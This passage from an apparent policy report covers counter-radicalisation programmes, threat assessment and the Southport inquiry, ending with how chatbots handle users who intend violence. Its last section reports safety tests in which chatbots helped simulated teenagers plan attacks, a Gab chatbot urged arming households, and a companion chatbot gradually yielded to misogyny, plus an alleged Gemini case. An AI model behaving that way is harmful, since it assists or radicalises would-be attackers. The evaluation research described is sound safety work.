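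Recent evaluations have not overcome this difficulty. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (November 2026) found evidence that Prevent has a positive impact on the people it supports. The auditors could not give their usual kind of verdict on value for money because it is so hard to prove that the programme reduces terrorism. They also criticised the Home Office for doing too little about rising workloads, which increase the risk that different panels will treat similar cases differently.

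Prevent Watch, a group that campaigns against the programme, responded with a statement titled *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective* (2026). The title overstates the audit's conclusion, but the statement also highlights the auditors' finding that the Home Office has done only limited work on whether Channel's interventions are effective. The research company Ipsos and University College London are now conducting a national evaluation of Channel, using case files, a survey of practitioners, and interviews with clients and mentors. The final report is due by the end of 2026. The evaluation should show much more about whom Channel helps and how, though Anderson did not expect it to capture long-term effects.

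### Reoffending after release

Convicted terrorists are easier to follow than Channel's clients, because courts record any new convictions. Between 2013 and 2019, prisons in England and Wales released 196 people convicted of terrorism offences. Six, or 3%, were later convicted of another terrorism offence. In *Overblown* (2020), Thomas Renard traced 557 people involved in jihadist terrorism in Belgium over three decades and found that fewer than 5% had returned to it. By comparison, more than a third of all adults leaving custody in England and Wales reoffend within a year, though that figure counts every kind of crime.

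A much less reassuring study, by Mary Beth Altier and colleagues, examined the autobiographies of 87 people who had taken part in terrorism and found that many had returned to it. These people often belonged to long-lasting groups they could rejoin, and people with long careers in terrorism are probably more likely to write a book about it. The measured rate of return therefore depends a good deal on whom researchers count.

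A low rate of reoffending is poor evidence that a programme works. If 3% of released terrorists reoffend after mentoring and 3% would have reoffended without it, the mentoring did not reduce reoffending. The British figure is also uncertain because it rests on only six cases among 196 people. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.5%, so even a programme that halved reoffending might have no detectable effect in a group this small.

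Several other things keep the rate low. Released terrorists live under close supervision, which can stop an attack without changing anyone's intentions. Many were convicted of possessing documents or raising money and may never have wanted to kill anybody. Some reoffend without being caught, and others have not been free for long. Some may have stopped only because they lacked skills that AI might supply.

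Reoffending rates also give equal weight to very different crimes. Usman Khan left prison in December 2018 after serving eight years for a terrorism offence. He had taken part in a programme for extremist prisoners and then in the Desistance and Disengagement Programme. In November 2019 he killed two people at a London conference on prisoner education, to which the organisers had invited him as a success story. His case shows how badly professionals can misjudge someone who appears to cooperate, but neither it nor the 3% figure establishes whether the programmes work in general.

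### Trials with people at high risk of ordinary violence

Shootings and assaults are common enough in some cities for researchers to run proper trials. Several tested cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice the thoughts that precede an action and respond differently.

Becoming a Man offers this kind of help to teenage boys at schools in poor and violent parts of Chicago. The boys meet weekly in small groups. In one exercise, a boy holds a ball in his fist and his partner has 30 seconds to get it. They nearly always fight over it, and the leader then asks why nobody simply asked for the ball. The aim is for boys to slow down when force seems necessary.

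Sara Heller and colleagues reported two randomised trials, of 2,740 and 2,064 boys, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (2017). While the programme ran, it reduced participants' arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50% and their total arrests by 28 to 35%. In the first trial, which had the longer follow-up, the effect on arrests did not last beyond the programme year, though more participants finished school. In a third trial, similar therapy in a juvenile detention centre reduced returns to the centre by 21%.

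READI Chicago offered adult men in far greater danger 18 months of paid work, along with cognitive behavioural therapy and other support. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2024), Monica Bhatt and colleagues randomly assigned 2,456 men either to be offered a place or to a control group. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. Of the men offered a place, 55% started, a high share for people with such chaotic lives.

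The programme did not significantly change its main outcome, an index combining three measures of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but chance could explain even a difference that large, because few men in either group were arrested for these crimes. Men whom outreach workers had recommended had 79% fewer such arrests and 43% fewer victimisations. Bhatt and colleagues had planned to examine this group before they saw any results, so they did not choose it because its results looked good. The finding still needs a second trial, since the main result for the programme as a whole was not significant.

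The benefits of therapy can last. In Liberia, Christopher Blattman and colleagues assigned 999 men involved in crime to eight weeks of therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. Ten years later, the men who had received both still committed less crime and violence than those who had received neither. The evidence for therapy alone was weaker.

### Whether the results apply to lone attackers

These trials show that a fairly short programme can change the behaviour of dangerous young men, which is evidence against the view that violent people are beyond help. Low self-control also correlates with political violence, so therapy that improves self-control might help some people who are moving towards such violence.

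Becoming a Man addresses quick reactions, but lone attackers rarely act on impulse. Ali spent years choosing between targets and made repeated reconnaissance trips. Teaching him to pause before acting would have had little effect, because he had already thought about the murder at length. The paid work in READI might be more relevant to attackers with a grievance about losing a job, but nobody has tested that.

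Recruitment would also be harder. READI found participants through an algorithm that used police records and through outreach workers who knew their neighbourhoods. A man who plans alone may have no record, and an outreach worker may never have met him. He may also have less reason to join. Many of the men in Chicago were in danger of being shot, but a would-be attacker who is willing to die would not join a programme for his own safety.

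Fading effects matter more for people who plan over long periods. Suppose a person's risk of attacking is the same in each of ten years, and a programme halves it in the first year only. The total risk over the decade falls by just 5%. This estimate may be too pessimistic for someone in a temporary crisis, because help during a few bad months could prevent the only attack he would attempt. For a committed person like Ali, a year of reduced risk would probably have only delayed the attack, if it had any effect.

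No trial provides direct evidence on whether casework prevents violence that kills thousands. The best argument for casework is that a difficult weapon takes a long time to prepare, which gives a mentor or therapist more time to change someone's mind. However, the people most likely to persist through months of laboratory work are also likely to be patient and practised at concealment, and both traits make casework harder.

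### Stigma, mistrust and other harms

Almost no one who enters a programme like Channel would have attacked anybody, so even small harms to clients could add up. Critics have long argued that Prevent stigmatises Muslims, discourages them from speaking freely and damages their trust in teachers and doctors. In 2017 a United Nations special rapporteur said that Prevent was having the opposite of its intended effect by dividing and alienating parts of the population.

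The Channel label can also interfere with ordinary help. Prevent Watch's *Why the Channel programme linked to the Prevent strategy* quotes a social worker who had sat on over 40 panels and thought that most of the young people needed mentoring or mental health care, and that the label made the right support harder to get. This is one person's account, published by a campaign group, but it fits Anderson's observation that panels see many clients with troubled families and mental health problems. Other people go through the worry of a referral and get no support from Channel. The Children's Commissioner for England found that 79% of the 4,715 referrals involving children in the year to March 2025 were closed without progressing through Prevent.

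Practitioners reply that Channel is voluntary and that a referral does not create a criminal record. Participation doesn't appear on employers' background checks. Anderson, who visited panels around the country, mostly met fair-minded public servants trying to help troubled people of any background. He also cites a survey published in 2020 in which 56% of British Muslims had never heard of Prevent. After a neutral explanation, 80% supported it, though 33% did so with qualifications. Support among the wider public was 85%.

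These replies answer some of the criticism. The survey is good evidence against the claim that most British Muslims reject the programme, but it is weak evidence of what people who have been through Prevent think. Their worries about data also have some basis. Channel keeps its records for six years after the final 12-month review, and the security service, MI5, can obtain information from Prevent when national security requires it. Anderson also saw unpublished evidence that people referred over Islamist extremism are less likely than others to consent to support. If mistrust is the reason, it keeps help from some of the people the programme is most meant to reach.

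People who believe Prevent has treated them badly have had a weak route for complaint. The unit that handles complaints received 55 in its first year and could not enforce its decisions. The government has since moved the unit into the independent commissioner's office and promised to decide by the end of 2026 whether new legal powers would be worthwhile, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026).

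Casework can also harm people without anyone noticing. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, researchers randomly assigned 506 boys either to several years of visits from a counsellor, who arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps, or to no help. When Joan McCord traced the men 30 years later, most of those who had received help remembered it as valuable. Yet they were no less likely than the others to have committed a crime, and among the men who had offended, those who had received help were more likely to have reoffended. Channel's mentors impressed Anderson with their certainty that their work helps, and they may well be right. But the Massachusetts counsellors also had good reason to believe they were helping, and the harm became apparent only when the men they had helped were compared with those who had received no help.

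## Spotting warning signs before an attack

Threat assessment begins with a report about a person and ends with a decision to help or restrict them. Practitioners developed it to prevent assassinations, school shootings and lone-actor terrorism, so nearly all the evidence concerns attacks with at most tens of victims.

### From a report to a decision

According to a police officer's witness statement to the Southport Inquiry (2025), counter-terrorism intelligence units received reports from local police, schools, hospitals, immigration officials and the public. Referrals to Prevent were only one part of what the units assessed.

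Suppose a man who has lost his job at a warehouse tells a former colleague that the managers will soon be sorry. The colleague tells the company, which calls the police. A threat assessment team would want to know whether he often talks like this, whether he owns a gun, and whether anyone has seen him near the warehouse since. The team might speak to his sister, check police records and read his public posts.

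The team then looks for warning behaviours, meaning conduct that suggests a growing risk. Attackers fit no single profile, so the man's age and opinions reveal little. Buying ammunition and starting to give away his belongings would matter much more. If the team is worried, it can combine help with restriction. Someone might help him appeal against his dismissal or see a psychiatrist, while the police remove his gun and the company changes its locks. The team reviews the case at intervals and whenever something important happens, such as the appeal failing.

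Waiting for an explicit threat would be a mistake. For the US Secret Service's *Exceptional Case Study Project* (1999), Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked a prominent person in the United States or approached one with a weapon. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Most people who do make threats never attack anyone.

Some experimental evidence suggests that threat assessment changes how institutions treat people who make threats. Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2012) ran a randomised trial in 40 Virginia schools with 201 pupils who had made threats. Those at schools trained in the method were more likely to get counselling and less likely to receive a long suspension. The trial was far too small to test whether the method prevents shootings.

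### What attackers tell other people

Attackers rarely warn their targets, but they often tell someone else. Threat assessors call this leakage. *Bombing Alone*, the study of 119 lone terrorists, found that 64% had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. Others knew of the attacker's grievance in 82% of cases. A 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters found leakage in 56% of cases. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 had leaked their plans, compared with about half of the adults.

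People who notice something worrying often keep it to themselves. In 54% of the FBI's cases, at least one person who had seen concerning behaviour did nothing about it, and someone told the police in only 41%. Making it easier to report a friend or relative could therefore prevent more attacks. For example, a mother may stay silent because she expects the police to arrest her son, and she might speak sooner if she expected them to help him.

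These figures probably overstate how clear the warnings were. Researchers collected them after the attacks, when a remark that had sounded like a bad joke had an obvious meaning. Leakage is also fairly common among people who never attack anyone. The University of Michigan survey suggests that about 20% of people with thoughts of shooting someone tell somebody, so leakage is only about three times as common among attackers. The comparison is crude because the groups differ in many ways, but it suggests that a leaked threat is weak evidence by itself, though still a reason to find out more.

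### Teams that join police and psychiatry

Police can see a person's criminal record and a hospital can see that he has stopped taking his medication, but neither may have the other's information. *Grievance-fueled violence* (Corner, McEwan and Logan, 2023) reports that Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK have created joint teams of specialist police and mental health clinicians to share such information.

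Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which opened in 2006, mainly handles people intensely preoccupied with politicians or the royal family. David James and colleagues (2010) followed 100 people the centre had rated as moderate or high concern and found that 86 had a psychotic illness. After the centre intervened, local services admitted 57 to hospital and community psychiatric teams took on another 26. Many of these people needed treatment and had not been getting it. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many attacks, if any, the centre prevented.

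Clinicians also help work out the cause of a fixation. Many people are fixated on a celebrity or a football team and never harm anyone. Kristinsdottir and colleagues describe three mental processes that can drive a more dangerous fixation. A delusion is usually a false belief that nobody else shares. An obsession is an unwanted thought that distresses the person who has it. An extreme overvalued belief is one the person cherishes, defends and shares with others. A psychiatrist may be able to treat a delusion with medication, but medication is unlikely to change the mind of someone whose belief has thousands of supporters online. The distinction is hard to make in practice, and its critics doubt that anyone can reliably recognise an extreme overvalued belief before a crime.

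Motive also affects what a threat means. One study that Corner and colleagues summarise examined 126 cases of worrying messages or approaches to public figures. Among people with a grievance, the number of threats was associated with whether the person approached the target. The researchers found no such association when they ignored motive. Corner and colleagues still consider the lack of empirical testing the field's main limitation.

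Identifying a would-be attacker does not guarantee that anyone can stop him. Ahamed Samsudeen, who stabbed seven people in an Auckland supermarket in 2021, had come to police attention five years earlier. Police had twice found him with a hunting knife and Islamic State material. When he left prison in July 2021, they began watching him around the clock, as Brooks and Barry-Walsh recount. Officers shot him dead within minutes of the attack starting, and all seven victims survived. Surveillance probably saved lives, but it did not change his intentions, and no police force could afford it for hundreds of people.

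### TRAP-18

Teams often use a checklist to make their judgements more consistent. The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is one of the best-known checklists for assessing lone terrorists. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy designed it around 18 indicators, which an assessor marks as present or absent.

Eight of them are warning behaviours that may appear close to an attack:

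- research, planning or preparation for an attack (called "pathway")
- fixation
- identification with earlier attackers or with the role of a soldier
- a first act of violence to test one's ability ("novel aggression")
- a burst of activity related to the target
- leakage
- signs of desperation, or a belief that only violence is left ("last resort")
- a direct threat

The other ten are longer-term characteristics, including a personal grievance, an ideology, failure at work, rejection by an extremist group and mental disorder. The tool produces no score or probability. A single warning behaviour is a reason to manage the case actively, while a cluster of longer-term characteristics is a reason to keep monitoring it.

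Meloy and Paul Gill (2016) applied the tool to 111 lone terrorists and found that 70% had at least half of the indicators. The tool therefore describes attackers reasonably well, but this result doesn't show whether it distinguishes them from angry, isolated men who never attack. Meloy and colleagues (2019) ran a more useful test, comparing 33 attackers in North America with 23 people who had worried the authorities but had not attacked. Pathway behaviour, identification, bursts of activity and signs of last resort were all more common among the attackers.

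Assessors can also apply it consistently. In a study of 22 European terrorists, Meloy and colleagues (2015) reported agreement between raters of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But those raters worked from completed cases, while a team assessing a live case has an incomplete file and does not know the outcome.

All these studies were small and retrospective, and the tool's designer led or co-wrote them. Brooks and Barry-Walsh describe TRAP-18 and similar tools as still in their "empirical infancy". Nobody has applied TRAP-18 to a large number of referred people and then followed them to see who attacked. TRAP-18 is therefore best used to remind assessors what to ask, so that those who find no sign of planning have at least checked for it.

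### Why rare attacks are so hard to predict

Even a very accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if few of the people tested were dangerous. The reason is the base rate, which here means the share of people in the group who would go on to attack. Let b be the base rate, s the share of future attackers the test catches, and f the share of other people it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flagged people who would attack = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

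Even a test far better than any existing tool would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose it caught 90% of attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. In a country of 50 million adults, of whom 50 will attack, it would flag 45 attackers and about 500,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in 11,000 would be an attacker. No police force could investigate them all, and a government that tried would disrupt the lives of about half a million innocent people.

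Now suppose that the authorities test only 10,000 people whom others have referred to them, and that one in 1,000 of these people would attack. The same test flags nine of the ten attackers and about 100 others. About 8% of those flagged are attackers, and a team could look carefully at all of the roughly 110 people flagged. The last row of the table assumes a weaker test, which catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 20% of other people.

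| People tested | Future attackers among them | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged who would attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million adults | 50 | 45 | 500,000 | 0.009% |
| 10,000 referred people | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10,000 referred people, weaker test | 10 | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

In a validation sample like Meloy's, with 33 attackers and 23 others, about 85% of the people the weaker test flagged would be attackers. Among referred people, the figure falls to 0.4% because attackers are much rarer. Good results from a sample that is more than half attackers are therefore weak evidence of how well a tool would perform in a police office.

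In this example, referral does more to find attackers than the test does. It raises the chance that a given person is an attacker from one in a million to one in 1,000, a factor of 1,000. The better test then raises the odds by a factor of 90, and the weaker one by a factor of four. Early intervention therefore depends on referrals from people, such as a teacher or brother, who know someone well enough to be alarmed.

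A programme can also help only the people who are referred to it. If only ten of the country's 50 future attackers are referred, even a perfect assessment would miss the other 40. With the better test, and help that works for half of those flagged, the programme would prevent four or five of the 50 attacks, or about 9%. Encouraging more reports could prevent more attacks, but a smaller share of the reports would probably concern future attackers. If referrals doubled to 20,000 but included only 12 attackers instead of ten, the test would catch about two more attackers and wrongly flag 100 more people.

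Several weak signs together can justify concern when none does alone. Suppose one in 1,000 referred people would go on to attack, and three separate reports about one person each describe something five times as common among future attackers as among the others. An assessor who considers each report alone would put that person's chance of attacking at about 0.5%. Combining all three raises it to about 11%, provided they are independent and do not simply repeat the same facts.

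### The Southport case

This last problem arose with the teenager who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, led the public inquiry and published his first report in April 2026. The Southport Inquiry (2026) traces the warnings back almost five years.

In October 2019 the boy, then 13, told the helpline Childline that he wanted to kill a pupil who he believed had bullied him. He admitted to police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times. The school excluded him. When a teacher at his next school, The Acorns, asked why he had carried the knife, he said "to use it".

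The Acorns referred him to Prevent on 5 December 2019. Staff reported the knife, his searches for school shootings and his request for a picture of a severed head. Six days later he took a taxi to his old school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife. He couldn't reach the boy he wanted to kill, so he hit another pupil with the stick. Prevent officers visited him at home in January and accepted his explanation of the searches. They closed the case at the end of the month, judging that he was extremely vulnerable but not a terrorism concern, and that other agencies were already supporting him.

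A second referral followed in February 2021, over social media posts about the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi. An officer decided the posts showed no extremist ideology. A third came in April, after staff saw that he had looked up a London bombing. He had also talked keenly about the IRA and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Officers closed both cases within about two weeks, using only the information on the referral forms, according to the Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025).

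He downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual in August 2021 and again in September. In March 2022 police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. The two trainee constables who dealt with the incident knew very little about his past and did not arrest him. Fulford concluded that officers who knew his history would have arrested him and probably searched his home, where they would have found the manual and the seeds he had bought to make ricin.

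The Home Office review found that officers had mostly followed procedure but made the wrong judgement, and that Prevent should have passed the case to Channel. The lack of an ideology was no reason to reject the case, since a letter to Prevent staff in June 2019 had already said that the scheme could cover people obsessed with mass violence who had no particular target group. In *The Southport Inquiry*, Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told Parliament that the thresholds were unclear and that officers had considered each referral separately.

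Fulford's main criticism was that no agency accepted responsibility for the danger the boy posed to other people. Agencies passed him round in what Fulford called a "merry-go-round" of referrals and closures. They lost or failed to share important facts, seldom asked what he was doing online, and used his autism to excuse his violence. Fulford stressed that it would be wrong to associate autism in general with violence. The boy's parents obstructed professionals and, in the week before the attack, failed to report that he was collecting weapons and intended to attack someone. Fulford found that the attack would not have happened if they had reported this. He also thought it "highly likely" that proper arrangements from December 2019 would have prevented the attack.

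An inquiry that starts with a murderer inevitably makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because it cannot show how many other boys with similar records never killed anyone. It is also unclear whether Channel would have helped, since it needed a parent's consent and this family resisted much of the support that other agencies offered. But the criticism of the police response in March 2022 holds even if nobody could have predicted a massacre. The boy was carrying a knife and said he wanted to use it, which was enough to arrest him.

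### Counting attacks that did not happen

Prevented attacks are harder to find than failures like Southport, which receive inquiries and headlines, but researchers have studied some. In *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), the Secret Service examined 67 plots against American schools between 2006 and 2018. Nearly all the plotters (94%) had told someone or written about what they intended. Friends and classmates were the most likely to have noticed, and many plots ended because one of them told an adult.

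Leakage is common before completed attacks as well as averted ones. In an earlier study of 37 American school attacks between 1974 and 2000, the Secret Service and the Department of Education found that someone else, usually another young person, had known of the attacker's idea or plan in 81% of cases. The similarity to the figure for averted attacks suggests that what happens after a warning matters more than whether there is one. It also reflects how cases enter each study, since a plot that nobody leaks is much less likely to be discovered and counted as averted.

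The number of attacks prevented is uncertain even when the plots are well documented, because some of the plotters would have lost their nerve or quarrelled with a partner. If between a quarter and three-quarters of the 67 plots would have gone ahead, the people who reported them prevented about 17 to 50 attacks. Even 17 would be a substantial achievement, since the Secret Service counted only 41 completed attacks at American schools between 2008 and 2017.

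Counts of averted attacks miss the earliest interventions. If a counsellor helps a lonely pupil before he has made a plan, there is no plot to record. The counts may also be inflated, because agencies have a reason to describe every worrying remark as an attack they stopped. Averted cases are good evidence that reporting can prevent shootings, but not a reliable measure of how often it does.

### Warnings of much larger attacks

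Very little of this research covers people who want to kill thousands or millions, though the few known cases did produce warnings. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had a long psychiatric history. In 2011, an expert panel concluded that his records, which no one at the laboratory had checked, contained enough to disqualify him from secure work. In 1994, residents near the Aum Shinrikyo cult's compound complained of strange smells. Police later found residue from sarin production in the soil, but they had still not raided the compound when the cult attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

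A weapon that is hard to make takes time and materials, so other people have more chances to notice the preparations. The Southport attacker bought castor beans, chemical equipment and machetes online. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* highlights the inquiry's finding that there were too few online tripwires to reveal a course of conduct like his. Sellers and laboratories may be better placed than teachers to notice such preparations.

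AI could remove some of these warning signs. A would-be attacker who tries to recruit a chemist or asks a stranger for advice risks alarming them. If he asks an AI model instead, other people may have less to report, though his chat logs could become a new source of warnings.

### Changes in British and American policy

British policy is moving towards treating a fixation with violence as a danger in its own right. A record number of people were referred to Prevent last year, according to CNA's *UK reports record numbers referred to anti-radicalisation scheme* (2026), and many have no clear cause. The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) found that 71% of referrals involving children had no clear ideology. At least 65% of those from schools and colleges went back to the school or college, nearly always without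 any support from Prevent.

In July 2026, the government accepted all of Fulford's recommendations for central government. The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) lists several changes to Prevent. A senior police officer must now approve the closure of any repeat referral, so that somebody considers the accumulated evidence. Under new guidance, a person doesn't need a clear ideology to qualify. Ministers also plan to close a gap in current law by making it a crime to prepare a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist motive, which would let police act on someone's preparations without having to link him to an ideology.

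No one has yet decided who should look after people who worry the police but do not belong in Prevent. Nine local authorities tested monthly meetings to make sure another service took on these cases. The pilot handled about 50 cases in a year, according to the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026), while Prevent receives thousands of referrals. The second phase of the Southport Inquiry, which began on 8 July according to Landmark Chambers' *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins* (2026), is considering whether one agency should take charge of such cases. Fulford expects to report in spring 2027.

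Funding does not seem to be the main obstacle in Britain. The National Audit Office found that Prevent had underspent its budget in recent years and saw little justification for this while local workloads were rising. It also wanted the Home Office and its partners to agree on which cases meet the threshold. Without that agreement, a larger budget could pay for more assessments with inconsistent results.

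The US federal government, by contrast, has reduced its support for prevention. The Department of Homeland Security's Center for Prevention Programs and Partnerships awarded about $18 million in 2024 to local prevention projects, including threat assessment teams. In 2025 the Trump administration cut most of the centre's staff and cancelled a similar amount in existing grants. Some states fund their own teams, including New York, which began paying for them in its counties after a gunman killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. The cuts were small compared with the federal security budget, but local teams that relied on the grants had few obvious alternative sources of funding.

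Federal policy also turned towards investigation in September 2025, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7. It directed the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate political violence and the networks behind it. According to the memorandum, the beliefs that motivate such violence include anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and hostility to traditional views on family. These beliefs are nearly useless as warning signs, because tens of millions of Americans may hold at least one of them.

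### The civil-liberties objection and possible safeguards

The memorandum illustrates a general objection to looking for future attackers. Once the authorities treat lawful opinions as warning signs, people have a reason to hide what they think, and a government can use prevention against its opponents. Even a fair system affects many harmless people. In the earlier example, the excellent test wrongly flagged 100 people for every nine attackers it caught, and those 100 might receive a visit from the police, lose a friend's trust or find it harder to get a sensitive job.

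According to the Home Office, British counter-terrorism police are considering whether to extend this scrutiny by checking the online presence of everyone referred to Prevent, rather than only those who pass the first stage. The change responds to a failure in the Southport case, but it would mean checking thousands of people a year, many of them children, whose cases the police now close quickly. Prevent Watch's *Prevent Learning Review* objects to the reasoning behind this change, arguing that the official review misleadingly treated Southport as a case that Prevent should have kept.

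The Children's Commissioner proposes a less stigmatising route, in which local safeguarding teams that include counter-terrorism police would assess children first and direct them to suitable help. A child with a disturbing interest in violence could then see a psychologist without entering a counter-terrorism programme. But safeguarding services are used to protecting children from harm, and in the Southport case they paid too little attention to the harm a child might do to others.

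Fulford suggests a higher threshold for stronger powers. He has asked the inquiry's second phase to consider whether the authorities should be able to monitor or restrict a young person's internet use, possibly under a court order. He thinks any such power should be limited to those who have already committed significant violence and show signs of a fascination with it that the internet is feeding. That limit would exclude nearly everyone who only says or reads something alarming. The power would have covered the Southport attacker from December 2019, but not someone like Ali Harbi Ali, who had not attacked anyone when his school referred him.

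## What AI companies can do about users who intend violence

Someone who hides a plan from his family may still describe it to a chatbot. An AI company can therefore learn about a would-be attacker before any teacher or doctor does. It can refuse him information, and it can also influence what he wants. The chatbot's replies may strengthen or weaken his grievance, the company can direct him to people trained to help, and its staff can warn the police. Nearly all the evidence concerns attacks that kill tens of people at most.

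### How chatbots respond to a grievance

Safety tests on extremism have mostly covered practical help with tasks such as planning an attack or making propaganda. The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark, a standard set of test conversations covering 11 chatbots, is meant to test an earlier stage, when a person's motive is still forming. The foundation supports an agreement that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019.

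Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, described two kinds of conversation to Jankowicz in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026). In "exploration" scenarios, the user mainly wants information, and a good chatbot recognises when to refuse or answer only in part. In "expression" scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and a good chatbot avoids pushing him towards a more extreme view of it.

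*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes a test of how chatbots handle such conversations. The test's designers draw on public material about extremism to write messages like those a vulnerable person might send. A panel that includes people who work with former extremists checks that the messages are realistic. An AI system then plays the user in a multi-turn conversation with the chatbot, and judges score the whole conversation against agreed criteria. The most basic criterion is that the chatbot must not escalate the user's ideology by endorsing extremist ideas or being the first to introduce them.

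A chatbot fails a scenario if a majority of the judges fail it. The foundation did not require unanimity because even specialists disagree about how a chatbot should treat someone who may only be venting. The benchmark is useful for comparing how often chatbots reply as most judges think they should, but it cannot measure whether a reply would calm a real user, because a simulated user has no intentions that a reply could change.

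Testing long conversations is important because safeguards can weaken as a chat goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in ChatGPT, Gizmodo reported. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two versions of ChatGPT. In the ordinary chat window, ChatGPT-5 flattered users less and reinforced their delusions less than the older ChatGPT-4o, which suggests that companies can reduce the problem. But the results were very different when the researchers used the API, the programming interface that automated tests normally use, so benchmarks run through the API may misjudge what users see.

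The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, tested ten chatbots for *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), using 180 conversations that covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* gives two examples of what went wrong. Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab, told a user worried about crime by migrants to "Arm your household now" and suggested a patrol of trusted white men. Nomi, a companion chatbot designed to act like a friend or partner, gradually gave in to a user who blamed feminism for harming men, and after ten exchanges it stopped defending feminism. Better training could probably correct a chatbot that gives in too easily, but it would not help where a company is content for its chatbot to promote such views.

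Chatbots also seldom try to talk a user out of violence. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys. Eight of the ten would help plan an attack, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The chatbots discouraged violence in 12% of cases overall, but Anthropic's Claude did so in 76%. If the testers ran the same number of conversations with each, the other nine averaged about 5%. Companies have since replaced most of these models, but so large a gap suggests that whether a chatbot discourages violence depends heavily on how the company trains it.

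A more serious accusation is that a chatbot can create a wish to attack in someone who had none. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a lawsuit in which the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, convinced him that federal agents were watching him. The family says Gemini sent him to Miami International Airport in September 2025 to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared, he attacked nobody, and he later killed himself. Google has said that the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play and that its models are not perfect. If the family's allegations, which no court has confirmed, are right, a badly designed chatbot can add to the number of would-be attackers.

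### Changing beliefs through conversation

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can weaken a belief concerns conspiracy theories. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed it for three rounds with an OpenAI model instructed to change their minds, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. In one of the experiments, about a quarter of those who discussed their theory finished below the midpoint of the belief scale, so most still believed it.

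In later experiments, the effect largely disappeared when Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without using facts. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the effect was about as strong when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. So the model's advantage over an ordinary counter-narrative seems to be that it can answer the particular evidence each person finds convincing.

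AI models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In three experiments with 2,724 Americans, Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version without safeguards increased belief about as much as it reduced it, and the standard version did nearly the same. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at increasing belief.

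Newer models can persuade better than professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so its influence is not limited to survey answers.

Persuasion seems to work much less well when it is slow and hidden. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against 3,160 people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This offers some reassurance that a slight bias in everyday answers will not radicalise many people. But the result may not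 hold for users with a grievance, because people usually care more about a personal humiliation than about an economic policy, and may bring it up every night.

None of these experiments tried to stop anyone from committing violence. The obvious next step would be a trial with people who already support violence, which the research on counter-narratives also lacks. Even a good result would leave doubts. Study participants have agreed to have the conversation, but someone planning a massacre can end it at any time. And while facts can undermine a factual claim, such as the story that one ethnic group is secretly replacing another, they are much less useful against the anger of a man who really did lose his job or a teenager's fascination with killing.

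Average changes in opinion also say little about the few people who would attack, since a chatbot could soften the views of 999 supporters of violence and have no effect on the one who will act. Giving up an attack may mean giving up an identity that someone has spent months building around it, which is far harder than donating a little money. Conversation is more likely to help people who have accepted a story that justifies violence but have not begun to plan an attack.

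### Directing users to human help

Companies already direct some users to human help, mainly to prevent suicide. ChatGPT gives users in distress the details of local crisis services and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Anthropic's Claude offers similar help, using the New Zealand company ThroughLine's directory of helplines in more than 170 countries.

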